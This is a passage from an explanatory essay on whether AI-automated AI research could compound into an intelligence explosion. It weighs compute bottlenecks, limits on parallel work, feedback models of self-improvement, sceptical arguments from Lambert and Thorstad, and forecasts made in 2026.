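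Surveys could provide better evidence of how well compute and researchers can replace each other. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to avoid losing frontier coding agents for three months, and separately how much of its staff. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of staff. If those losses are equally bad, compute matters somewhat more than staff at the current mix. But these answers don't show how well one could replace the other if the mix changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than the two separate gains would suggest, it would be hard to substitute one for the other.

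### Would sample efficiency and prediction loosen the limit?

An agent that learns more from each experiment needs less computing power to reach the same finding. For example, in Whitfill and Wu's model, if researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size of a frontier run as from the frontier run itself, the same chips provide a thousand times as many useful experiments.

A one-time gain of this kind raises the limit on research effort but does not remove it. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited researchers can at most double research effort. If each experiment became ten times as informative, the limit would rise to 20 times the original effort, but progress would still reach it. For gains to keep compounding, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from experiments as their other abilities improved.

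Some of the savings described earlier are limited. An agent can switch to shared random seeds only once, for example. In Karpathy's search, 20 of 700 changes helped, so an agent that predicted perfectly which changes would help, but still ran each of those changes once, would need one run per useful change instead of 35. That 35-fold saving would be very valuable, but prediction could then save more runs only by replacing the real test altogether.

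Compute could also limit how much a new algorithm helps. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that many algorithmic advances have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme version, capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising $A$ further has no effect unless $T$ also rises.

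Recent experience at Anthropic counts against the extreme version. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. If frontier models can improve without much larger training runs, near-frontier experiments need not keep requiring more compute, which weakens the case for Whitfill and Wu's second specification. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Companies may be able to train better models with the same amount of compute only because they use so much compute for experiments.

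### How much research can happen at once?

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen one step after another. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, usually over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests in parallel.

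In most growth models, enough extra researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell argues that "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research and combining the results, limits how many researchers can do useful work at any given time. If these tools improve at least as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, they do not hold back an explosion. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology under development, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

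AI systems that do research have an advantage over people because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Similarly, a thousand copies of a search agent that favour the same ideas will repeat much of one another's work. Shared memory can prevent exact repeats, but it can't supply ideas that none of the copies would think of.

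The time needed to build a successor also limits the pace. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the feedback with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, $a$ is how much an improvement could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of that benefit that survives testing and integration into the next system, and $\sigma$ now stands for the rate at which research gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, even with unlimited chips. Faster growth would require a shorter cycle or a higher $\mathcal{R}$.

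More chips or staff can therefore make progress faster without pushing $\mathcal{R}$ above 1. Conversely, a company might pass the threshold before its progress looks unusual. In Burtsev's model, companies can also pass the threshold together even if none would alone. Suppose two companies each retain 0.7 of a gain per cycle, and each also receives a benefit worth 0.4 of the other's gain. Each would fall short by itself, but together they reach an $\mathcal{R}$ of 1.1.

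### When the gains stay in one area

AI systems are better at some parts of AI research than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes a step that accounts for half the cost of training 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only 49.5%, and further progress depends on the other half.

Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. If a routine already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. The speed exercises described earlier mostly involve the first type of work, so they may overstate how long fast gains can last.

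AI systems might instead keep getting better at AI research but hardly improve at other things, such as negotiating or running a business. The feedback loop could then continue, since it needs only research skills. But it would slow down if the next advance needed a skill that had lagged, such as the judgement to find a new way of learning.

Success in a narrow area could also remove the limit. An agent trying only to improve a benchmark score might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm that could learn during use, which would spread the gains to many other tasks. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any particular reason why acceleration would fizzle out, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

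Burtsev's model shows how compounding might last for a while and then end. In the model, $x$ measures progress towards the limit of a research paradigm, such as the current way of building language models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Research gets harder at a rate of $2/(1-x)$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the strength of the feedback that survives the development process divided by that rate. If the strength is 3, $\mathcal{R}$ starts at 1.5 and falls below 1 once $x$ passes a third. Capability keeps rising after that, but the gains no longer compound. A new paradigm could move the limit and start another period of compounding.

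### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, thinks that AI systems will become central to building their successors but that progress will still look more linear than exponential. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that recursive self-improvement needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and more agents and computing power to produce more repetition and waste.

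Compounding could slow because AI systems can automate only a narrow range of research. Karpathy's agent lowered a model's error on a test set, but a model with lower error isn't always more useful to users. Developers have to improve many measures at once without damaging others, and Lambert says the best researchers excel at making many ideas work together. Lambert also says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks. Lambert doubts that getting better at some tasks will make models better at building themselves. Similarly, Hanson doubts that a general ability to optimise exists.

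Lambert also cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This is weak support, because patents vary enormously in value and their number depends on the law as well as on inventiveness. The examples from model training are much more relevant.

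The best reply to Lambert is that a loop can lose efficiency and still amplify itself. In Burtsev's formula, friction lowers $\chi$, the share of a gain that reaches the next system. If an improvement could raise later productivity three times as fast as research gets harder, the process could lose up to two thirds of that benefit before $\mathcal{R}$ fell to 1. Lambert would have to show that the losses are that large, or that they grow as companies add more agents. The second claim is plausible, and Trammell proposes testing it by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period and finding the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

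Events since March 2026 also count somewhat against the forecast of linear progress. METR later found that Anthropic's models had been gaining on its benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, whereas linear progress would have meant a constant rate. However, the index favours tasks with checkable answers, where Lambert expected rapid gains. A better test would be whether users' work, or the hardest parts of post-training, sped up by a similar amount.

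### The philosophical case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that this would require an extraordinary period of sustained growth, so its supporters need strong evidence, and that the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom have not provided it.

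Thorstad gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. Even exponential growth in an input may produce only linear growth in performance. For example, computing power grew exponentially for decades while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly.

The chess argument is less damaging than it first appears, because compounding depends on how much each step up the scale helps research. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation already includes this kind of relationship. Each tripling of efficiency adds the same 7 points to the index, so exponential growth in efficiency gives only linear growth in the score. The gains can still compound if each point raises research effort by about 15%. Thorstad's argument would succeed if each point raised it by much less.

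The demand for evidence is harder to answer. Researchers now have data that Chalmers and Bostrom lacked, and thezvi reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck at Anthropic. But a year of progress at about twice the old rate is far short of growth by orders of magnitude. The measurements give more reason to take the hypothesis seriously than researchers had in 2024, but they don't show how long such growth could last.

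### How far apart are the forecasts?

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of that scenario. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely only on such AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Before the update, even the most bullish forecaster among them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only a 50% chance of such AI arriving before 2029.

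*Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. It calls the move towards earlier dates broadly right and many of the updates overdue, but warns that some people may be overreacting. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

Naam thinks that forecasts of this kind rely too much on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal data can be used to estimate the length of real research tasks that its agents complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons predicted. This is a serious objection to forecasts of what AI systems can do without help, but it is less relevant to research in which AI mostly assists people, which METR thinks accounts for most of the current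 speedup.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. The 2040 date isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's date, because automating all work requires much more than automating AI research.

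Forecasters can also reach very different conclusions by disagreeing only about $\beta$. In the growth equation, capability takes 18 units of time to increase a hundredfold if $\beta$ is 0.5, 4.6 units if it is 0, and 1.8 units if it is −0.5. If the unit is one year, two people who agree on today's capabilities and rate of progress could still disagree about when the hundredfold gain will arrive, with one expecting it in less than two years and the other in 18.
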